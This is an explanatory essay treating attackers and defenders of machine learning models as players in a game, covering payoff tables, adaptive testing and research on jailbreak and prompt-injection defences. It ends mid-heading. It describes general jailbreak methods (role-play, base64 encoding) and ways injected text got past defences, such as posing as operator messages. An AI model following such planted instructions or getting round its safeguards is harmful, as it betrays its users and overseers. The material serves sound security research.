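# Attackers and defenders of machine learning models as players in a game, and the value of disclosing tested attacks

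## The players, their moves and what counts as a tested attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. An attacker is anyone who tries to make a model misclassify an input or do what its operator forbids. A defender is anyone who trains, deploys or guards the model. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the idea of treating the two as players in a game to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. In that paper, the players are a spam filter and a spammer who rewrites his messages to get past it. The same description now also fits image classifiers and the language models behind public chatbots.

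Ordinary machine learning assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training examples. Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that attackers break this assumption by deliberately choosing unusual inputs and that, once they find one that works, they can send it repeatedly. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its security, which depends on what attackers do next.

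How do attackers' and defenders' responses to each other determine the security of a deployed model? Who benefits when someone publishes a record of which attacks on a model succeeded and which failed?

### One classifier and one chatbot

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be physical. For example, researchers have fooled classifiers that read road signs through a car's camera by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In most laboratory work, the attacker changes the pixel values directly. Given an image x with true label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε.

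The limit ε is mostly a convenience. A stop sign that has been changed only slightly is still a stop sign, so researchers can reuse the old label without having anyone check the new picture. Goodfellow calls this a toy game, useful for basic research but a poor model of real security problems. Field evidence supports him. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing a δ.

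Goodfellow also insists that an adversarial example need only be *intended* to fool the model, whether or not it succeeds. If the term covered only successful attempts, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition, and there would be no point in measuring it.

A chatbot's developer may train it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon. The developer may also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these safeguards. NIST sorts manual jailbreaks into two families. Some make parts of the model's training conflict, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses. Others exploit gaps in its safety training. For example, a model may be able to read base64 (a standard encoding of data as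 letters and digits), but its safety training may have included few refusals of base64 requests, so an encoded request can get through when the same request in plain text would be refused.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies distinguishes it from a single toxic output. A universal jailbreak is far more valuable to an attacker because it lets them carry out a harmful project that needs many exchanges with the model.

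Prompt injection has a different victim, the user. Suppose the chatbot also reads its user's email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the model follows them against the user's wishes, perhaps by forwarding private files. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST uses the term more broadly and calls it "indirect prompt injection" when the instructions are planted in outside material. The narrower sense is more useful here because a user who attacks a chatbot directly is usually attempting a jailbreak.

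The common measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate depends on how many times testers try each attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested prompt injection on an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as email and a command line. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57 percent when testers tried each attack once and 80 percent when they tried each one 25 times, with the same model and tasks. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are dated, but the effect of repeated attempts is still relevant.

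### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend heavily on access to the model. With full access, called white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. He can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's error, and move every pixel in the direction that increases it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, repeats small steps and brings the image back within the ε limit after each one.

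An attacker without the model's parameters may still see its scores, such as "stop sign, 92 percent". He can change the image slightly, check whether the score falls, and repeat this many times to estimate the direction he could have calculated from the parameters. If the model returns only its answer, he can start from an image it already gets wrong and move towards the original while staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. This takes more queries, but according to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 against a classifier.

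Some attackers cannot query the target while they prepare. They can instead build attacks on a surrogate model, which is a model of their own, and these attacks often work on the target too. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues with five image classifiers. The researchers built images to fool four of the classifiers at once and tried them on the fifth, which labelled between 0 and 6 percent of them correctly, depending on which model was the target. An attacker who can send queries can also train the surrogate to imitate the target's outputs. The more closely it does so, the better the attacks transfer.

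The natural surrogate for a chatbot is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The choice of surrogate seems to matter. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold, so success against a weak model is a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a strong one.

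A developer defending a model can limit attackers' access to it by withholding scores, capping the number of queries, banning suspicious accounts or keeping the parameters private. Each of these is as much a move in the game as retraining the model, and each also has a downside for honest users.

### Payoff tables and two kinds of game

Describing the contest as a game means listing the players, the actions open to each, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. With two players and a few actions, this fits in a payoff table. Suppose the chatbot's developer can run only one extra screen per message, either for encoded text or for role-play, and the attacker has prepared one attack of each kind. The entries below are invented attack success rates, in percent.

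| | Attacker encodes the request | Attacker uses role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Defender screens for encoding | 10 | 50 |
| Defender screens for role-play | 70 | 30 |

One number per cell is enough if the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker wants the number high and the defender wants it low.

A pure strategy is one fixed choice, and no pair of pure strategies is stable here. If the defender screens for encoding, the attacker does best with role-play. The defender then prefers to screen for role-play, so the attacker returns to encoding. The defender switches back to screening for encoding, and the cycle repeats.

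A mixed strategy picks among the choices at random with set probabilities. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the screen for each message, encoded requests succeed (10 + 70)/2 = 40 percent of the time and role-play succeeds (50 + 30)/2 = 40 percent of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring either. If the attacker encodes a quarter of his requests and uses role-play for the rest, he succeeds 40 percent of the time against either screen, so the defender gains nothing by changing the odds. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

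That calculation assumes that both players choose without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the follower sees that choice before making their own. If the defender must install one screen permanently and the attacker can find out which, the defender's best option is the screen for encoding, and role-play then succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the attacker instead commits to one kind of attack before the defender picks a screen, the attacker succeeds at most 30 percent of the time. The same table therefore gives 50, 40 or 30 percent, depending only on what each player knows when choosing.

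Deployed models mostly fit the version of the game in which the defender moves first. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi give the example of a spam filter, which is already in place when spammers send it test messages to find its boundaries. They argue that moving first also gives the defender some advantage, because she can influence how hard an attack will be. If a filter relies on features that a spammer can't change without ruining his message, he has few easy ways to evade it.

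The zero-sum assumption is convenient but often wrong. Goodfellow's example is a face recognition system at the door of a secure building. Any misidentification is an error for the defender, but an intruder gains only if the system mistakes him for someone with access. Attackers also spend effort on their attempts, and defenders lose something when they turn away honest users, but neither loss is a gain for the other side. Assuming the worst can also reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to expect an adversary who could alter the data at will, the classifiers lost accuracy if the real attacks were mild. Classifiers trained to expect an adversary for whom drastic changes would spoil the attack did well overall across mild and severe attacks. An analyst who assigns payoffs is therefore making a judgement about what real attackers want and what constrains them.

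### The anatomy of a record

Real payoff tables have no invented numbers to fill them, so somebody has to try the attacks. A record of tested attacks is a list of attacks tried on a model, and each entry needs at least these fields:

- the attack itself, with the access the tester had, and whether the tester designed it against this particular defence (an adaptive attack) or reused an older one
- the version of the model and of every safeguard around it
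- the effort, in attempts, working hours or computing time
- the outcome, and how the tester judged it

The version field is easy to get wrong because one product name can cover more than one model. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CAISI found the later one significantly more robust to known prompt injections. Safeguards change even faster than models, sometimes during a test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked. An accurate entry would list the jailbreak as "succeeded" for the earlier configuration and "unknown" for the last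 one.

The record should also include the six hours it took to develop this jailbreak. Davies reports that for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, while testers still broke every system they tried. A record of outcomes alone would show no progress over those months. Effort is hard to compare, however, because it comes in different units. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and there is no agreed way to convert GPU hours into hours of a skilled person's time.

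Recording only whether a model was ever broken also leaves out how often attacks succeed. In the prompt injection contest, every one of the 13 models was successfully attacked at least once, so this measure would rank them all equal, although CAISI found that they differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. The result can also depend on how success is judged. This is fairly straightforward for prompt injection, since the agent either sent the files or did not. Jailbreaks are harder to judge. Some automated attacks search for replies that begin with "Sure", which may be a sign that the model is complying, but a reply can open that way and contain nothing useful.

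A failed attack is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the version of the model tested. An invented entry might read, "Encoded request for weapon instructions, Chatbot A, failed." It omits that the tester made ten attempts in half an hour on the March release, which had a screen for encoded text. The developer removed that screen in May because it kept blocking programmers. If the attack works one time in twenty and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so ten failures are likely even with a defence that leaks. A hundred failures would be much stronger evidence that the defence works, since the same attack would fail that many times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The entry is nearly useless for judging the model in use after May, because that model lacks the screen that may well have stopped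 the attack.

In CAISI's tests of the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time. An entry stating that known attacks on the model mostly failed would have been true both before and after the testers developed the new ones.

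## Who moves first

In the payoff table above, attacks succeeded 50 percent of the time when the defender committed first and 30 percent when the attacker did. The gap can be much wider. Suppose the chatbot's developer can still run only one screen, but each screen now stops every attack of the kind it targets and none of the other kind. The entries are again invented attack success rates, in percent.

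| | Attacker encodes the request | Attacker uses role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Defender screens for encoding | 0 | 100 |
| Defender screens for role-play | 100 | 0 |

The attacker succeeds every time if he can find out which screen the developer has installed, because he then uses the attack it doesn't block. If he has to commit to an attack first, the developer installs the screen that blocks it, and he fails every time.

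To put this generally, write V(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. A defender who commits first knows that the attacker will answer with whatever works best, so she picks the defence whose worst case is least bad. The result is min_d max_a V(a, d). If the attacker commits first, the result is max_a min_d V(a, d). In every zero-sum game,

max_a min_d V(a, d) ≤ min_d max_a V(a, d).

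To prove this, take any attack a′ and any defence d′. The defender's best reply to a′ keeps the success rate at or below V(a′, d′), because she could choose d′. The attacker's best reply to d′ achieves at least V(a′, d′), because he could choose a′. So min_d V(a′, d) ≤ max_a V(a, d′) for every pair, including the attack that makes the left side largest and the defence that makes the right side smallest.

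Moving second therefore never hurts in a zero-sum game, and it often helps. The two sides are equal when some pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium, as would happen here if a single screen stopped both attacks. (A hidden coin toss for each message would bring the rate to 50 percent.)

The defender of a deployed model has usually moved first, so the right-hand side is the number that matters in practice. A patch starts a new round, but the attacker can then study the patched version. If the developer has released the parameters for download, she can't patch the copies that people already have.

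### From spam filters to adversarial training

Early theory did not always give the attacker the last move. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started from the habits of spammers, who padded their messages with innocent words, broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, and found new tricks once filters caught the old ones. In its model, the spammer incurs a cost for every change to a message and gains if the message gets past the filter. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost.

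Finding a Nash equilibrium of this game is generally intractable, and Dalvi and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to assume that an opponent plays optimally, so they analysed a sequence of moves instead. The defender first builds a filter on the assumption that nobody tampers with messages, the spammer responds optimally to that filter, and the defender then builds the best filter against that response. In their spam experiments, this second filter greatly outperformed a standard one. But the spammer in the model assumes that the defender is unaware of him, so he does not prepare for the second filter. The model therefore does not cover a spammer who waits for the second filter and then probes it.

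In the model, both sides also have full knowledge of each other. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic for the attacker and asked how he could learn what he needs. They found efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence from each feature, and demonstrated these methods on spam data. An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works may therefore soon find out.

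In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer modelled a game in which the defender moves first. Zhou and colleagues describe it as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In the inner problem, the attacker changes his data to do as well as he can against a given classifier, weighing success against the effort of making the changes. In the outer problem, the defender chooses the classifier that will do best after the attacker has responded. This is computationally hard in general, so Brückner and Scheffer solved a special case in which the attacker can change features without restriction and his losses vary smoothly with the predicted label. One version of the resulting classifier resisted attacks better than the baselines.

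Adversarial training gives the players the same order. The defender chooses model parameters θ to solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, E is the average over training examples, and δ is any change within the limit ε. Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker replies to the model. In practice, developers approximate this by alternating. They find adversarial examples against the current model, update the model to classify them correctly, and repeat.

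### Why attack and retraining can cycle

In the min-max problem, the defender anticipates the attacker's reply, whereas in the alternating procedure she only responds to his last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this difference can keep training from ever converging, even for a simple linear classifier.

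Suppose, for example, that one weak feature averages +0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, and that the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02.

1. The model learns from clean data that a higher value means class A.
2. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in class A and raises it by 0.02 in class B. The averages are now −0.01 and +0.01.
3. The model retrains on these examples and learns that a *lower* value means class A.
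4. Against the new model, the attacker does best by pushing the other way, which moves the averages to +0.03 and −0.03. The model retrains and returns to its first rule, and the attacker returns to his first attack.

The game has an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that both classes average zero. The feature then carries no useful signal in either direction, and the model ignores it. Other attacks would do more damage to a model that relied on the feature.

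For linear models, a formula gives the attacker's best reply. The defender can put that formula into her objective and minimise once, which makes her a true leader. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating training on artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70 percent of the time, and some 2,000 weak ones. Alternating training produced a model with 100 percent accuracy on clean data and 0 percent under attack. The model that anticipated the attack scored 70 percent on both. When they trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20 percent with alternating training and about 80 percent when the defender anticipated the attack.

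It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. There is no formula for the best attack on a neural network, and the cycling depends on how completely the model adjusts in each round. When the handwriting classifier took only one small training step per round, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps, alternation lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack, and with three it lost almost 20. By analogy, a developer who retrains until the latest jailbreak stops working, and then waits for the next one, is closer to the version that cycles.

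### Jailbreaking as a leader-follower game

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a jailbreak as a conversation in which the defender leads each round. She commits to answering, refusing or redirecting, and the attacker reads her response before writing his next message. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other outcome scores 0 for both. In the paper's example, a chatbot responds to a suspicious role-play request with a safer tip. This avoids an immediate jailbreak but keeps the conversation going and gives the attacker something to build on, so a defender who looked several moves ahead might have refused.

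Nobody can write out the full tree of possible conversations, so Han and Zhu borrow a search method from robot motion planning. The method grows a tree by stepping repeatedly from a known point towards a random new one, and here the points are prompts. Their defence runs this search to guess what an attacker might ask next. It stores every prompt, real or simulated, that produced a jailbreak, and blocks new prompts that are very close in meaning to a stored one.

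They tested the defence against attackers who used the same kind of search. On the model DeepSeek-V3, with 200 queries allowed, a plain search found 54.4 jailbreaks on average without the defence and 13.3 with it. A search that concentrated on promising branches found 79.0 without it and 39.4 with it. The defence helped less on Llama-3.1-70B, where it cut the stronger search's successes from 33.8 to 27.2 with 100 queries allowed.

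These experiments can show that the defence works against an opponent who searches the way it does, but not how it would fare against a true follower, who would study the blocking rule and reword prompts until they fell outside the blocked region. On DeepSeek-V3, just switching to the other variant of the search tripled the number of jailbreaks that got through. The game as written also doesn't penalise uselessness, so a chatbot that refuses every message scores 0, the best possible result for the defender. The experiments count blocked prompts and jailbreaks, but not honest requests that the defence turned away.

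### How a test can reverse the order

Goodfellow thought the order of play explained why adversarial examples remained an unsolved problem. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. He considered this case hardly more interesting than ordinary training on varied data. His example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out bots. The website is the attacker here because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it has to move first. Software has been able to read text CAPTCHAs since 2013.

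A static attack also lets the defender move second. Suppose a developer downloads a list of known jailbreaks, builds a defence, runs the list against it and reports that almost nothing got through. She could study the jailbreaks while building the defence, but whoever wrote them had never seen it. In the two-by-two game at the start of this section, a list of encoded requests would lead her to install the screen for encoding and report an attack success rate of 0 percent, even though role-play would succeed every time.

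A defender can get a misleadingly good score without cheating. Against any defence, the average success rate of a fixed list of attacks can't exceed that of the best attack available, so the test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If she adjusts the defence until the average falls, she lowers that bound but doesn't necessarily make the model safer. The same problem affects anyone who uses a record of tested attacks to evaluate a defence. Once the defender has used the record to decide which attacks to stop, a good score on it means much less.

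Researchers who work on image classifiers took several years to start testing defences with adaptive attacks, and longer to do it well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences and defeated every one, even though almost all had come with adaptive tests. For most of the thirteen, they reduced accuracy under attack to that of a model without the defence.

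Many of the original tests had been called adaptive without properly adapting the attack to the defence. Designers often reused, unchanged, an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that didn't track whether the classifier made a mistake, so even a perfect search could fail to find an adversarial example. One defence kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then caused erratic jumps inside the network, which left an attacker with no useful gradient to follow. This makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, and attacks that use only a model's scores or final answers can sometimes succeed where gradients fail.

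The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

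### Twelve language model defences

Five years later, much of the research on language models had gone back to static testing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, judged the state of adaptive testing there to be worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Their team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences of four types:

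- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted material, such as a document or a tool's output, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. RPO adds a passage optimised to resist known jailbreaks.
- **Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
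- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the text has taken control. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs.

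The team used four families of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the best and uses what it learns from them to propose more. Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to choose which words to swap. They work less reliably on text than on images, and the team tried them only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attacks, an attacking language model proposed a text, received the response and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. The team updated the attacking model's parameters to favour whatever scored well and gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In the search attacks, one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts while another rated the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The fourth family consisted of attacks by more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000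 in prizes.

The researchers tried only the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence. They checked the successes by hand because automated scoring had proved easy to game. One attacking model, for instance, got a high score by repeating a phrase many times.

AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark built largely around office tasks, provides the cleanest comparison for seven of the defences. The static attack is a standard template included in the benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the automated search. All figures are attack success rates.

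| Defence | Type | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
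| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest argument against static testing. The old template never works on this model, so the test will give a perfect score with any defence or with none. The adaptive search succeeds three times in four against the same undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness over the undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75 to 47 percent with Spotlighting, and PIGuard and Model Armor also lowered it. The difference may be partly luck, since the search varied a good deal between runs, and the team expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Still, it seems safer to conclude that the defences offer little protection on most models than that they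 offer none.

The defences trained on known attacks did worst. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that attacks from the static benchmark succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. The attacking model most often got through by disguising its text as a message from the system's operator. Against RPO, whose designers had optimised its wording against earlier jailbreaks, reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time and gradient attacks 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues compare these results to work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of adversarial examples also failed. Image classifiers became robust only when training included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of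 attack included in that search.

Data Sentinel's failure suggests that a min-max objective isn't enough by itself. Its designers had used one to train the detector to catch adaptive prompt injections, and had reported that it missed almost none. The reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The attack made almost no progress at first. Midway through training it partially succeeded a few times, and it quickly improved on those attempts. Testers who stopped early would have concluded that the attack had failed, and perhaps that the defence was sound.

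In the contest, people broke every defence they faced. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, without being told whether a defence was in place. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

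The automated search for attacks tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, and the researchers noticed no strategy that was wholly new to the literature or the internet. The winning attacks worked because they adapted known ideas to the specific defence, so a defender who knows every published type of attack may still not know which version will get through.

### Would a real attacker have the budget?

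Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A defence that this team can break might still hold up well enough in practice, since few criminals have the resources of three AI companies. But security researchers conventionally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result of a test depends on the defence and not on the tester's limits. Some defences, such as encryption, do rely on the amount of computing needed to break them, but breaking good encryption takes more than anyone has. The team would not give the same credit to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours.

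Their own figures are a more direct answer to part of the objection. Depending on the defence, successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries for Gemini-2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini. These medians somewhat understate the effort because they leave out the cases in which the search never succeeded, but almost anyone can run a hundred queries.

Access is a bigger problem than budget. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Someone who plants instructions in a stranger's email sees none of this, though he may be able to practise on his own account if the product is on sale. Details of how a defence works can also help an attacker. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without those details and 95 percent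 of the time with them.

Breaking a defence once also doesn't mean breaking it easily. In the MELON challenge, 11.1 percent of contestants' submissions succeeded against an undefended version of Gemini-2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.4 percent succeeded when MELON was in place. That is a large difference if each failure sets the attacker back. In the PromptGuard challenge, however, submissions succeeded more often on most models with the defence than without it. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim that these defences are worthless, but it does not justify the near-zero attack success rates that their designers had reported.

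Filters also make the defender's model less useful. Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary tasks on the benchmark without any defence, but 39 percent with PIGuard, the most resistant filter in the table.

The twelve defences did not include one promising type, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. The team left this type out of the search experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent would already have decided what to do by the time it read the planted instructions. A defender who uses this design can move first, in full view of the attacker, and still win, because she has removed the attacker's good replies instead of trying to recognise them. According to Nasr and colleagues, however, the design works only for a limited range of tasks and makes the agent noticeably less useful, since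 many jobs require an agent to decide what to do next from what it has just read.

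## Secret and randomised defences

In the game with two perfect screens, a hidden coin toss for each message cut the attack success rate from 100 to 50 percent, even if the attacker knew about the coin. Secrecy can therefore help a defender a great deal, but how much it helps depends on what she keeps secret.

The defender can hide the design of her defence, such as the fact that she screens for encoded text. She can disclose the design and hide its parameters, such as the weights of a safeguard classifier. Or she can disclose both, choose at random among several defences, and hide only which one is in use. The *policy* is then the list of possible defences with the probability of each, and the *draw* is the defence chosen for a particular input.

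Keeping a defence's design secret seems to offer limited protection against capable attackers. Nasr and colleagues' search got past the MELON defence on Llama-3.3-70B about three times in four without access to the details of its design. Once such details leak, the developer can't make them secret again.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual assumption that the attacker knows the design goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published an essay on military cryptography in 1883. He held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. He also wanted correspondents to be able to change the key whenever they liked.

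The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a design. An army can keep the design of its cipher machine secret, provided that its messages would still be safe if the enemy captured a machine. One reason for the principle is that correspondents can recover from a leaked key by picking a new one. If their security depended on the machine's design, they would have to replace every machine once the design leaked.

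It is less clear what counts as the key of a machine learning model. The obvious candidate is its parameters, but they make a poor key for several reasons:

- People choose cipher keys at random, and knowing one key reveals nothing about another. Training produces a model's parameters, and models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, which is why attacks built on a surrogate model often transfer.
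- A good cipher protects its key even from someone who has read many encrypted messages. A model's answers help an attacker to imitate it.
- Changing a key takes a moment. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and the new model may have the same weaknesses as the old one.

An attacker may not need the secret. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel without having to guess its secret key.

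The random draw is a better analogue of a cipher key, because the defender can easily make a new one for each input. But a fair choice between two screens is a key of only one bit, while a modern cipher key has at least 128, far too many to guess. The attacker guesses the draw correctly half the time, and if he can retry, he gets another guess.

### Does it help to know that a model is defended?

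*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from knowing that a defence exists, which is about the least a developer can reveal about it. The attacker prepares adversarial examples on a surrogate model and has one attempt at the target, without querying it first.

They ran nine published attacks on 181 image classifiers. Some were ordinary models, which they call undefended, and the rest came from a public collection of models built to resist adversarial examples. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The images came from two standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the targets' loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate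 is the one with median robustness.

| | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended targets | 71.43 | 20.85 |
| CIFAR-10, defended targets | 2.54 | 9.00 |
| ImageNet, undefended targets | 33.21 | 8.16 |
| ImageNet, defended targets | 1.70 | 4.22 |

In every row, the attacker does better when his surrogate matches the target. Two weak attacks did not follow this pattern against defended ImageNet models, but the strongest attacks did. Fenaux and colleagues also tried ten defended surrogates of increasing robustness on CIFAR-10 and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred.

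Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. The best attack using an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points.

### One game solved by hand

If the attacker wants to match the defender's choice, the defender has a reason to hide it. Fenaux and colleagues quantify this by treating each attack as a zero-sum game. The defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker picks a surrogate of either kind. The entries below are the percentages of ImageNet images that the target misclassifies under VNI-FGSM, a refinement of the fast gradient sign method designed to transfer well.

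| | Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | Attacker uses a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender deploys an undefended model | 58.16 | 34.84 |
| Defender deploys a defended model | 30.01 | 36.41 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender always deploys a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate. The undefended model makes slightly fewer errors than the defended one on attacks built with that surrogate, so the defender would want to switch to it. The attacker would then want to switch to an undefended surrogate.

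Suppose she deploys the undefended model with probability q. The expected error rate is

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

if he uses a defended one. He will pick whichever is larger, so she does best where the two are equal. That gives 29.72q = 6.40, or q = 0.2153. She should leave the model undefended 21.53 percent of the time, and the error rate is then 36.07 percent whatever he does. The same calculation from the attacker's side has him use an undefended surrogate 5.28 percent of the time.

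Now suppose the defender has to choose one kind of model and tell the attacker which. An undefended model would have an error rate of 58.16 percent, so she picks the defended one. He matches his attack to it, and the error rate is 36.41 percent. Revealing her choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both datasets. The defender was worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. They also solved a more realistic game in which the attacker could choose among the nine attacks as well as between surrogates. In that game, revealing her choice left the defender no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, even when a developer reveals only that her model is defended.

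### Revealing a policy and revealing a draw

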